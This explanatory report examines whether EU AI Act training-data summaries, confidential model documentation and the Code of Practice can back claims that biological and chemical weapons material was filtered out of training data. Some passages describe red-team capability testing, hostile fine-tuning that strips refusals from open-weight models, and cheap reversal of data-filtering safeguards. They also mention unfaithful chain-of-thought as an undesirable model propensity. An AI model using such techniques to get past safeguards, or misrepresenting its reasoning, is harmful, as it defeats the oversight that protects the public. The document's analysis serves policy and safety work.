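# Training-data disclosure rules and what they can certify about hazardous content

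## What would a developer have to show to claim that hazardous material was excluded?

Training-data disclosure means describing, to the public or to a regulator, the material an AI model learned from. The law now requires some of this. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks, such as a large language model) to publish a summary of its training content on a form that the European Commission issued in July 2025. California has its own disclosure statute, AB 2013, and some dataset makers voluntarily write documents called datasheets.

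People who worry about biological and chemical weapons would like to learn from training-data disclosures whether a model was trained on material that could help someone build such a weapon and, if it wasn't, whether that makes the model safe to release. How much a disclosure can help them depends on how developers assemble the data, what counts as hazardous, and how much the developer claims.

### How the training data comes together

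A large language model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. A token is a short unit of text, often a common word or a piece of a longer one, and averages about three quarters of a word in English. During training, the developer's software compares the model's predicted token with the real one, adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the real token more likely, and repeats this process trillions of times.

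OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, both report an amount of text in the form's highest category, more than 10 trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens is roughly 7.5 trillion words, which would take a person about 57,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep.

Both companies list much the same kinds of data. They use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and run their own crawlers, programs that move from page to page saving what they find. They add other public datasets of code, mathematics, scientific text and captioned images. They also use non-public material from licences, partnerships and third parties' private datasets. They include user data, such as chats and coding sessions, subject to users' settings and the companies' terms. Anthropic also acquired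 physical texts, and OpenAI had experienced professionals create examples of office work.

Training data can also include synthetic data, which is text that one AI model writes to train another. OpenAI names three of its earlier models as sources and says it also used specialised internal and third-party models. Neither company discloses what share of its data is synthetic, but figures from more open developers show how large that share can be. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, four of which trained on 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, and the team did not check most of that text. Nobody compared the mathematical solutions with reference answers or ran the generated code. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes another model, which trained on 17 trillion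 tokens. Over 8 trillion synthetic tokens were generated for it, most of them rephrasings of web text.

The data does not all arrive at once. The largest K2-Horizon model shows the usual order:

- Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing. The model read 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and synthetic material, and this stage gave it most of its knowledge and its general command of language.
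- Mid-training continued the same exercise on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, with longer documents and more worked reasoning.
- Post-training sharpened the model for particular jobs. It practised tasks such as search and tool use while a checking program scored the results, and it then imitated demonstrations. At this stage commercial developers also train a model to behave as an assistant and to refuse dangerous requests.

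Hazardous text can enter at any of these stages and from any of these sources. A filter on the web crawl doesn't screen a private dataset added six months later, or text generated by another model. So a developer who claims to have excluded hazardous material has to state which data the claim covers.

### Hazardous content and illegal content

Hazardous content is material that could give someone real help in causing mass harm, for example by building a biological or chemical weapon, whether or not it is legal to publish. Illegal content is material that the law forbids people to possess or distribute, such as child sexual abuse material. The two overlap much less than one might expect.

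A peer-reviewed paper on how a virus enters a new type of cell can be lawful and useful to vaccine researchers. A cautious developer might still want to keep it out of a model's training data, because the same findings could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. OpenAI says its measures against illegal content may include keyword rules, classifiers (programs trained to sort documents into categories) and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. These measures could catch all illegal material and still leave the virology paper in the training data.

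Hazardous material has no agreed definition comparable to the legal definition of illegal material, so each developer sets its own. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe how they filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at Anthropic. They used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They acknowledge that some information is dual-use, since general scientific knowledge serves both malicious and legitimate users. A stricter threshold removes more of the dangerous material but also tends to remove ordinary chemistry and biology. "Hazardous" can therefore come to mean whatever scores above the developer's chosen threshold. That may be a sensible way to run a filter, but to assess a claim of exclusion, an outsider needs a definition detailed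 enough that two readers would classify the same document the same way.

### Three strengths of exclusion claim

An exclusion claim is a statement that hazardous content was kept out of the training data. These claims come in three strengths, which require very different evidence.

The weakest is a process claim, which is a claim that the developer applied a stated measure. Fortune (2025) quotes one from the document that accompanied OpenAI's downloadable model of that year: "we filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. To support such a claim, a developer needs records showing what the filter was, which datasets it ran on, when it ran relative to the training run, and how many documents it removed. An auditor could check all of that with access to the pipeline that collects, cleans and mixes the data. But a process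 claim can be true even if the filter missed nearly all the hazardous material.

A quantity claim goes further by limiting how much hazardous material remains. To make one, the developer needs to know the filter's recall, which is the share of hazardous documents it catches. If the data held *D* hazardous documents and the recall is *r*, then *D*(1 − *r*) of them remain. With 20,000 hazardous documents and a recall of 95%, 1,000 remain. But nobody knows *D* in advance, and recall is measured on test documents, so the figure applies to the real data only if the real data resembles the test documents.

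The other route is to sample the filtered data. Suppose experts read *n* documents chosen at random and find nothing hazardous. If a share *p* of the documents were hazardous, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. A clean sample of 10,000 therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that at most about 3 in 10,000 documents are hazardous. In a large collection, that still allows many hazardous documents. The K2 Team built a search index over 994 million documents from its web data, and 3 in 10,000 of those is about 300,000. To bring the limit down to a thousand, the experts would have to read about three million documents, find nothing, and make no mistakes. An AI model could do the reading, but the limit would then be only as reliable as the model's recall.

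A count of documents is also a crude measure of danger. One detailed protocol may matter more than a thousand passing mentions, so a count could be accurate without showing how dangerous the material is.

The strongest claim is an absence claim, that no hazardous content remains. Sampling cannot establish this, because the upper bound of 3/*n* on the hazardous share never reaches zero. The developer would have to examine every item by a method that never errs, or use data that already carries reliable labels. Some fields have such data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences, where a standard biological taxonomy marks which entries come from viruses. They could therefore remove every entry with a viral label, along with its close relatives, but the exclusion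 is only as complete as the labels. Web pages and machine-written text have no such catalogue, so an absence claim about trillions of tokens of them depends on trusting the filter.

### From clean data to a safe model

For developers and regulators, clean data is usually a means to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adopt the idea from British safety practice in other industries. They suggest that a safety case should show that the estimated probability of catastrophe is below an agreed threshold, such as 0.1%. They distinguish four arguments a developer could include: that the model is unable to cause the harm; that control measures would prevent it; that the model would behave well even though it could do harm; and, for very advanced systems, that trustworthy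 AI advisers vouch for it.

The first of these is the inability argument, which holds that a model cannot do a dangerous thing, whatever it is asked. Clymer and colleagues want this to hold "in any realistic setting", including one where the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Developers normally support the argument with tests. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how someone might use the model to cause the harm and designs stand-in tasks that any such plan would require. The testers then show that the model fails those tasks even after fine-tuning, or further training on a small, chosen set of examples. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case like this, in which the developer breaks the claim down into capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model has crossed none of them.

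A model may fail a test because of the tester's limits rather than its own. The red team might have missed a strategy that a real attacker would find. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) acknowledges in a footnote that an argument that a model lacks a capability could in theory rest on an understanding of the system rather than on tests. A developer would be making this kind of argument by claiming, from the training data, that the model fails because it never had the chance to learn.

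The need for that argument depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can put safeguards around them. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic therefore can't argue that the model is unable to help with such weapons, and relies instead on safeguards in the generally available version and on vetting for access to the less restricted one.

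This option is mostly unavailable for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user can switch off any filter that sits outside the model. Refusals are not much more reliable, because the model still holds the knowledge and fine-tuning can remove the refusal. People have already shared thousands of text models altered in this way. The developer also cannot recall a model once it is released.

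Knowledge that the model never learned is harder to restore. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (AI Security Institute, 2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights for this reason. However, Maiwald and colleagues calculate that reversing the safeguard in that experiment would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. Any protection comes mostly from the scarcity of such data and of the skill to use it.

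A developer must establish four things, in order, to base an inability argument on a disclosure. The questions that follow test them.

1. The disclosure is true. The developer applied the measures it describes to the data that actually trained the model. Honest people can get this wrong, for instance when one team adds a dataset after another team has run the filter.
2. The filtering worked. It caught the hazardous documents, or enough of them, across every source and stage, including the synthetic text.
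3. The model therefore lacks the knowledge. This doesn't follow automatically. Models can infer things that no single training document states, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.
4. Lacking the knowledge, the model cannot do the harm. A user might paste the missing virology paper into the prompt, connect the model to a search engine, or fine-tune it on the excluded material.

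Proving a process claim shows only that the disclosure is true. Proving a quantity or absence claim, if the developer could do so, would also show that the filtering worked. The last two steps concern the model, so documents about its training data are not enough on their own to establish them.

The argument also gets weaker with each step. An assessor who gives each of the four steps a 90% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 66% chance (0.9⁴). If a step fails, a catastrophe does not necessarily follow, but the developer has to go back to testing what the model can do or, where the weights are still private, to controlling who uses it and how.

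## What does the EU's public summary template ask for?

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". They must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Open-source developers must publish a summary too. Most of the other model documentation the Act requires stays confidential, so an outsider looking for signs of hazardous content would start with the summary.

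An EU law opens with numbered paragraphs called recitals, which explain the purpose of its articles. According to Recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so as to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights under EU law. The duty to publish a summary arose from copyright concerns. *Sufficiently detailed* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) traces it to amendments that the European Parliament proposed after organisations of authors and other rightsholders raised concerns about AI training.

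The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and the Commission's reasoning. The Commission expects the summaries to have readers besides copyright holders. People may want to know whether a company trained on their personal data, and businesses that build on a model may want to judge how diverse its data is. The Commission also mentions researchers, who could use a summary to evaluate "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". That phrase is the notice's closest reference to hazardous content, and it seems to have had little effect on the form. The Commission says it asks for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully.

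### From size bands to synthetic data

The summary covers every stage of training, from pre-training to post-training, and all types of data, whether or not copyright protects them. It leaves out input that a model receives while in use, such as documents that a search tool fetches, unless the model learns from it. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become its provider reports only the data it added and points to the original model's summary for the rest. A reader may therefore have to follow a chain of summaries to learn what data went into a single model.

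In Section 1, the provider identifies itself and the model, then reports the amount of training data for each modality, such as text or images. It can tick one of three size bands or give an approximate size in another unit.

| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
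| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The bands are so wide that a provider that used 2 billion tokens of text ticks the same box as one that used 9 trillion. Providers measure the data after cleaning and filtering and give no figure for the amount before, so a reader can't work out how much the filters removed. Section 1 also asks for the languages, the date of the latest data and a general description of the types of content. The Commission gives "scientific text" as one example, and a provider could probably give no more detail than that.

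Section 2 covers the data sources and requires much more detail for some than for others. It is most specific about public datasets, which are collections compiled by a third party that anyone can download for free, including snapshots of Common Crawl. The provider must name and link to each "large" public dataset. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used in training for any modality it contains.

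If a provider uses 10 trillion tokens of public text, it does not have to name a text dataset of up to 3 per cent of that, or 300 billion tokens. This is equivalent to 30 million scientific papers of 7,500 words (about 10,000 tokens) each. Ten thousand such papers, which might be enough to teach a model a good deal of virology, would total 100 million tokens, one three-thousandth of the threshold. The provider would still have to cover them in a general description of its smaller public datasets, but the form suggests only broad headings for this, such as the modality, the language and whether the content includes personal data or copyrighted works.

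Because the threshold is a percentage, it rises with the total. A provider that adds a huge web archive to its public data can leave larger specialist datasets unnamed than before. The rule also limits the list to 33 datasets, since no more than 33 can each exceed 3% of the same total. A provider that drew equally on 40 text datasets would not have to name any of them. However, the Commission bars providers from splitting a dataset to get under the threshold.

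When a provider names a dataset, outsiders can download it and search it for dangerous material, which is probably the form's most useful feature for a biosecurity researcher. But a provider that used only part of a dataset need only indicate its general approach to choosing that part, so a researcher who finds a worrying paper in the public version cannot tell whether the provider filtered it out.

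The template asks for much less detail about private data. For datasets licensed commercially from rightsholders, the provider says whether it has any such licences and ticks the modalities. A company that licensed the complete archive of a virology publisher could answer "yes" and "text". The Commission's reason is that rightsholders already know about the agreements they signed. That makes sense if the summary is for rightsholders, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what the model was trained on. For other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, the provider lists the main ones if their use is already public knowledge and otherwise describes their content in general terms.

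A provider that collected web pages with its own crawlers must disclose the crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour (whether they respect paywalls, for example), the collection period, and a comprehensive description of the content and the kinds of site. It must also list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

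Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gives figures in *EU Training Data Transparency* that suggest how much such a list covers. In FineWeb, a public web dataset with pages from 4 million domains, the top 1,000 domains account for 13% of the pages and the top 10,000 for 28%. A large company that had crawled the same sites itself would have to list about 400,000 domains, which would cover well over 28% of the pages. A small firm could list only the top 1,000, leaving out the sites that supplied about 87% of the pages.

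A biosecurity researcher would learn fairly little even from the longer list. A domain name identifies a whole site, and a large scientific archive holds vast numbers of harmless papers alongside the few hazardous ones. A small site that hosts one detailed protocol would rank near the bottom by size. For domains outside the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders and other interested parties, on request, whether they scraped protected works from a particular site, but providers can decline.

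For user data, the provider says whether it trained on people's conversations with its AI models or on data from its other products, describes those products in general terms and ticks the modalities. For synthetic data, it names any general-purpose models on the EU market that generated the data and links to their summaries where it can. It must also give some information about other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. This can include a general description of what those models were trained on, partly so that companies can't hide a source by passing it through another model. The provider doesn't have to say how much synthetic data it used or what the data is about, or report using AI to clean or enrich existing data. A final field in Section 2 covers all other data, such as books the provider scanned or examples it paid people to write.

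Section 2 describes the main routes by which data reached the model and names some large collections. Readers can use it as a list of sources when asking whether a provider's filter covered all of them. Section 3 deals with whether the provider filtered them at all.

### Section 3.2 and lawful hazardous content

Section 3 covers how the provider processed the data, starting with copyright in Section 3.1. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (analysing them with software) unless the rightsholder has opted out. The provider describes how it found and respected those opt-outs, including any technical protocols it follows, and says whether it has signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

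Section 3.2, "Removal of illegal content", is the only required part of the form about keeping harmful material out of the training data. It has a single field, for a "general description of measures taken". A short note above the field sets its limits, each of which matters for exclusion claims.

Section 3.2 concerns measures against content that is illegal under EU law. The Commission's main examples are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of works protected by intellectual property rights. Terrorist content includes some hazardous content. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online, it covers instructions for making weapons or hazardous substances if their purpose is to help someone commit a terrorist offence. The regulation exempts material published for research or education. A poison manual from an extremist forum would therefore probably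 fall within Section 3.2, but a journal article would not, even if its chemistry were better.

The Commission calls such measures "advisable" where the training data is likely to contain illegal material, but does not require them. A provider that had taken none could apparently complete the field truthfully by saying so, although it might then face trouble under other laws.

The description can also be very general. The note mentions blacklists, keywords and model-based classifiers as possible measures, but does not require "specific details about the provider's internal business practices or trade secrets". A provider need not report its classifier's threshold, which datasets it screened, how many documents it removed or what share of illegal documents its filter catches. An auditor would need most of these details to check even a process claim.

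Finally, the Commission excludes "data selection practices", such as selecting data to make a model more capable. A developer that added virology papers to improve its model's knowledge of biology would have no reason to mention them in Section 3.2. Removing virology papers for safety also falls outside Section 3.2, because the papers are lawful. It is less clear whether that removal counts as a data selection practice, since its purpose is safety and not performance.

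Suppose Company A removes child sexual abuse material by comparing files with known examples but does not filter biology content. Company B uses the same method to remove this material and also removes every paper it can find on making viruses more transmissible. Both could fill in Section 3.2 with the same words, and both answers would be complete and true.

Company B could describe its biology filter in Section 3.3, an optional box for other information about data processing. The Commission encourages providers to use this box for measures relevant to people's rights under EU law, and a weapons filter doesn't obviously fit that description. But the notice also says that providers may disclose more than the template requires, so Company B seems free to include it. The Commission expects everything in a summary to be accurate and in good faith, so a statement there might carry more legal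 weight than the same sentence in a blog post. Because the box is optional, though, a blank one doesn't show whether the provider has no filter or has a very good one that it prefers not to discuss.

A completed template can therefore support a process claim about hazardous content only if the provider chooses to include one. The form has no field for figures on how much hazardous material remains, which a quantity claim needs, or for evidence that none remains, which an absence claim needs.

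### Checks, fines and dates

The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly and ask for corrections, but it does not plan to examine the data itself. The European Commission's online text of *Recital 108* says the AI Office should monitor compliance without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data "in terms of copyright compliance". Read literally, that limit applies only to copyright, so the office could check for other things. The Commission's notice sets a broader limit, ruling out checks on "whether specific content has been used or not". The office might well notice a blank field or an answer that contradicts the provider's other publications. It would probably miss a false statement about a particular set of papers unless someone inside the company reported it.

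A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million.

The duty to publish the summary took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers launching a model since then must publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market, both on their website and wherever else they distribute the model. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. They may leave out information that they can't recover, or could recover only with disproportionate effort, as long as they state and justify the gaps. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

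Providers often keep training a model after its release. If the new data requires a change to the summary, the provider must update it at six-month intervals, or sooner if the change is "materially significant". The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this rule but doesn't define "materially significant". To a reader worried about weapons, a few hundred million tokens of specialist biology might be the most significant in the training set. But they would be a tiny share of a set of 10 trillion, so a provider could reasonably think it had six months to update the summary, and the update might not mention biology at all.

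### The dispute over detail

The Commission defends the template as a compromise between transparency and trade secrets. Recital 107 requires the Commission to take "due account" of confidential business information, and the Commission says it weighed the rights on both sides, as the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires. It treats the exact mix of sources and how a company curates its data as commercially sensitive, so the form asks for bands instead of percentages. It asks for more about public datasets because anyone can already see what they contain. It also wanted a form that small companies could complete without much trouble.

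The template's main critics are Open Future, a European think tank, and the Mozilla Foundation. More than a year before the template appeared, Warso and colleagues at the two organisations published a blueprint for a more demanding form.

| Subject | Commission's template | Open Future and Mozilla's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Overall size | One of three bands for each modality | Total number of tokens or works; number of datasets and their size in gigabytes |
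| Individual datasets | Public ones above the 3% threshold, and the main private ones if publicly known | Every dataset, with its percentage of the training data |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the modality | The source, the licence and whether the deal is exclusive |
| Crawled domains | Top 10% by amount of content | Top 5% or 100,000 domains for each modality, with weights |
| Filtering | General description of measures against illegal content | Methods and cut-off points, with enough detail to understand the reasons for them |

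Warso and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate secrets, but they object to using secrecy as a blanket excuse. They argue that hiding the sources of training data protects the largest companies from competition as well as scrutiny, since smaller firms can't see where good data comes from or who might license it to them. The Commission in effect answers that its template gives rightsholders enough information to act on. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of a company's competitive advantage lies in its list of data sources. Neither offers much evidence, and the companies that could supply it have a stake in the answer.

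In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), written a few days after the template came out, Warso credits the Commission with adopting the blueprint's categories of data source and its coverage of every training stage, but complains that it watered down the detail. Warso particularly criticizes the rule on crawled domains, which calls for a list that is "representative" across modalities without defining the word. If a company ranks all its domains together, sites full of text could push out the smaller number of sites that supplied its images or video. However, the Commission asked for a longer list than the blueprint did. For a crawl of 4 million domains, 10% is 400,000, four times the blueprint's alternative of 100,000.

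The objection most relevant to hazardous content is about filtering. Warso predicts that general descriptions will invite boilerplate, and suggests that a company could satisfy Section 3.2 by writing "We implemented appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms." That seems right. Such a sentence is a process claim with almost no detail about how the company filtered its data.

The blueprint would have required more disclosure. Its questions on filtering cover all the training data, not just illegal content, so a developer that filtered out dangerous biology would have had to explain how it did so and where it set the cut-off. The full list of public datasets, including small ones, would also have let outsiders look up each one. But developers would not have had to report how many documents a filter removed or missed, so the blueprint would not have supported a quantity claim either.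 Some details should stay private whatever the form, because a public list of the documents that a weapons filter removed would help people find the material the filter was meant to keep from them.

Another criticism is that the form relies on free text. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, developed a scoring system for summaries and found it hard to decide what a good answer to each field would be. They had no access to the discussions behind the final version, so they could not tell why the Commission had chosen some fields and left out others. Answers also varied in form, which made them laborious to compare. The researchers recommend more structured questions, fuller guidance on what each field should contain, tests of the form with its intended users, and a central website for all the summaries. These changes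 would make summaries easier to find and compare, but none would add a field for hazardous content.

### Has the Commission revised the template?

In the notice, the Commission promised to monitor how the template worked and to review it where necessary, possibly before enforcement began in August 2026. It does not appear to have changed the template. The French version of its download page, *Avis explicatif et modèle pour le résumé public* (2025), still lists the template under its original publication date, 24 July 2025.

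Pressure to change the template has come from concerns about copyright. In the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a non-legislative resolution of 10 March, members asked the Commission to treat the template as a living document and keep improving it. They also said that providers should publish an itemised list of every copyrighted work they used, and that information about third-party content is not a trade secret. Such a list would go far beyond the Open Future and Mozilla blueprint. It could also incidentally help biosecurity researchers check whether a given virology paper was used, because most scientific papers published recently are under copyright. But it would miss most synthetic data, because text written entirely by a model generally has no copyright.

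The European Commission did not take up the idea. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) defends the existing template as clear and uniform and repeats that the Commission will review the form where necessary. The Commission also says it will explore other ways to help rightsholders get the information they need to license their works and enforce their rights.

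According to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026), the Commission began asking in May whether rightsholders have adequate access to information about training data, and it may propose legislation in early 2027. In September it opened a targeted consultation, which runs until 3 November and covers the use of copyrighted material in AI, online piracy, payments to musicians, and copyright in scientific research (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). If this leads to a more detailed disclosure duty, the drafters will most likely have designed it for authors and publishers, and a field for lawful but dangerous biology would have to come from a separate initiative.

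## What else must developers document, in the EU and California?

Besides the public summary requirement, the AI Act has three sets of rules that bear on training data. Article 10 covers AI systems used in sensitive settings, Article 53 requires a confidential file on most general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds safety duties for the most capable ones. California separately requires developers to post a notice. Regulators read some of these documents in confidence, so developers could be more candid about dangerous biology in those than in public ones.

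### Article 10 and high-risk systems

The Act's most detailed rules on data quality are in Article 10 and apply to providers of high-risk AI systems. A system is a finished product with a purpose, as distinct from the model inside it. It can be high-risk because of its use, such as choosing between job applicants, or because it is part of a product that already needs independent safety approval, such as many medical devices.

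The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. A provider must manage its training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's intended purpose. (Developers use validation data to tune a model and testing data to measure the result.) The provider has to attend to:

- its design choices, and its assumptions about what the data measures;
- the origin of the data, how it was collected and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection;
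- preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and enrichment;
- whether enough suitable data exists, and any gaps that would prevent compliance;
- biases that could affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The data must also suit that purpose, represent the people or situations concerned well enough, and be as complete and error-free as the provider can make it. It must reflect the setting where people will use the system, so a provider that trained a diagnostic tool on patients from one country might need more data before selling the tool in another.

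According to *Recital 67*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these rules are meant to ensure that high-risk systems perform safely and as intended, and don't become a source of discrimination. The concern is with systems that make mistakes or treat people unfairly, whereas weapons instructions are dangerous when they are correct. An accurate protocol for growing a pathogen has no errors to correct under Article 10. For some products, the article can even favour keeping such material, since a tool for diagnosing rare infections needs fairly complete data on dangerous microbes. Article 10's reference to health and safety doesn't change this, because it applies only to biases in the data.

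Article 10 also doesn't bind general-purpose models as such. It belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and general-purpose models have a separate chapter. If a company builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model, the company is the provider of the high-risk system and has to comply. How far its duty extends to the model's training data is debatable, since the company didn't choose that data and usually can't inspect it. Even on the broadest reading, the company would be checking whether the data is suitable for choosing job applicants, not whether it contains information about weapons.

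The provider records its data practices in a technical file, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page sets out what the file must contain. National authorities can request the file, and any independent body that has to approve the system also reads it, but the public does not see it.

None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

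Another rule in the omnibus comes closer to linking training data with dangerous output. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited providers from marketing systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. A recital lists data cleaning as the first example of a safeguard, before refusal training and output controls. To count as adequate, the safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider under investigation could therefore cite its data filtering as part of its defence. But the rule concerns illegal content, and the omnibus has no similar rule for weapons.

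### The confidential file on general-purpose models

Article 53(1)(a) requires a provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page reproduces the list of minimum contents. The documentation must cover the training data's type and origin, how the provider obtained, selected and curated it ("cleaning, filtering, etc."), and its amount, scope and main characteristics. It must also cover measures to detect unsuitable sources and biases. The level of detail should suit the model's size and risk profile.

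Providers can write much of this on the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which is part of the voluntary code of practice. The form gives recommended lengths for its main fields on data:

| Field | Recommended length | Shared with companies that build on the model? |
|---|---|---|
| How the provider obtained and selected the data, including methods for generating synthetic data | 300 words | No |
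| Scope and main characteristics | 200 words | No |
| Curation methods | 300 words | Yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | 400 words | No |
| Measures to detect biases | 200 words | No |

That adds up to 1,400 words for a dataset that may exceed 10 trillion tokens. Still, the AI Office can learn things from the form that the public can't learn from the summary. Providers report the amount of data to two significant figures, so the office might see 15 trillion tokens where the public sees "over 10 trillion". They also describe the models and methods they used to generate synthetic data.

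Hazardous content could come up in the field where the provider describes any methods it used to detect sources that are unsuitable "considering the model's intended uses". The European Commission gives illegal content, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate imagery and unlawfully processed personal data as examples, but says the list isn't exhaustive. A developer that forbids its users to work on weapons could reasonably treat weapons manuals as unsuitable and explain how it screens for them. Another developer, which lists biomedical research among its model's intended uses, could conclude that every virology journal is suitable, and it too would have filled in the form properly.

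The field also concerns data sources, and most hazardous papers come from respectable sources. A developer could check the reputation of every website it crawled without looking for dangerous documents on them. Under curation methods, the form's example of filtering is removing irrelevant content such as advertisements. The form does not require the number of documents removed, the filter's threshold or its recall. A provider is likely to give at most a process claim, though probably a fuller one than in the public summary, since it has 400 words and the answer is confidential.

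That reader may never see it. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, and may request only what is strictly necessary for its task. National authorities must go through the AI Office and meet a similar test. A company building a product on the model receives its part of the documentation without having to request it, but as the table shows, the only information about data in that part is a description of the curation methods and ticked boxes for the types of data and where they came from.

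Many open-source developers don't have to keep the file. The European Commission's *Article 53* page describes an exemption for models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses systemic risk. This is presumably because people can study such a model for themselves, but the exemption doesn't require the developer to release the training data. These developers have the most need to show that a model never learned something dangerous, because they can't withdraw it after release, yet they may not have to tell the regulator how they filtered the data.

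The form is optional, since providers can document the same information in another way. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission lists 21 signatories of the full code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency duties. Meta is not on the list.

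### Safety reports for the most capable models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly those that rival the most advanced models in capability and could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted this part of the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered.

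The chapter mentions training data, though Article 55 doesn't. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess. One is that the model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors. A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

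The chapter gives eight examples of safeguards, beginning with "filtering and cleaning training data". Its only illustration of data to filter is data that might give a model undesirable propensities, "such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and it is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached the answer. The chapter distinguishes propensities, or what a model tends to do, from capabilities, or what it is able to do, and it lists weapons under capabilities. The illustration therefore concerns how a model behaves rather than what it knows about weapons.

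This probably doesn't stop a signatory from using a filter against dangerous knowledge. The illustration is only an example, and Samwald and colleagues encourage the development of methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Removing papers on making viruses more transmissible while keeping ordinary virology would be one such method, although that passage doesn't mention filters. The chapter also requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, taking into account how the provider will release the model. For an open-weight model, this requirement favours filtering over refusals, because fine-tuning can remove refusals.

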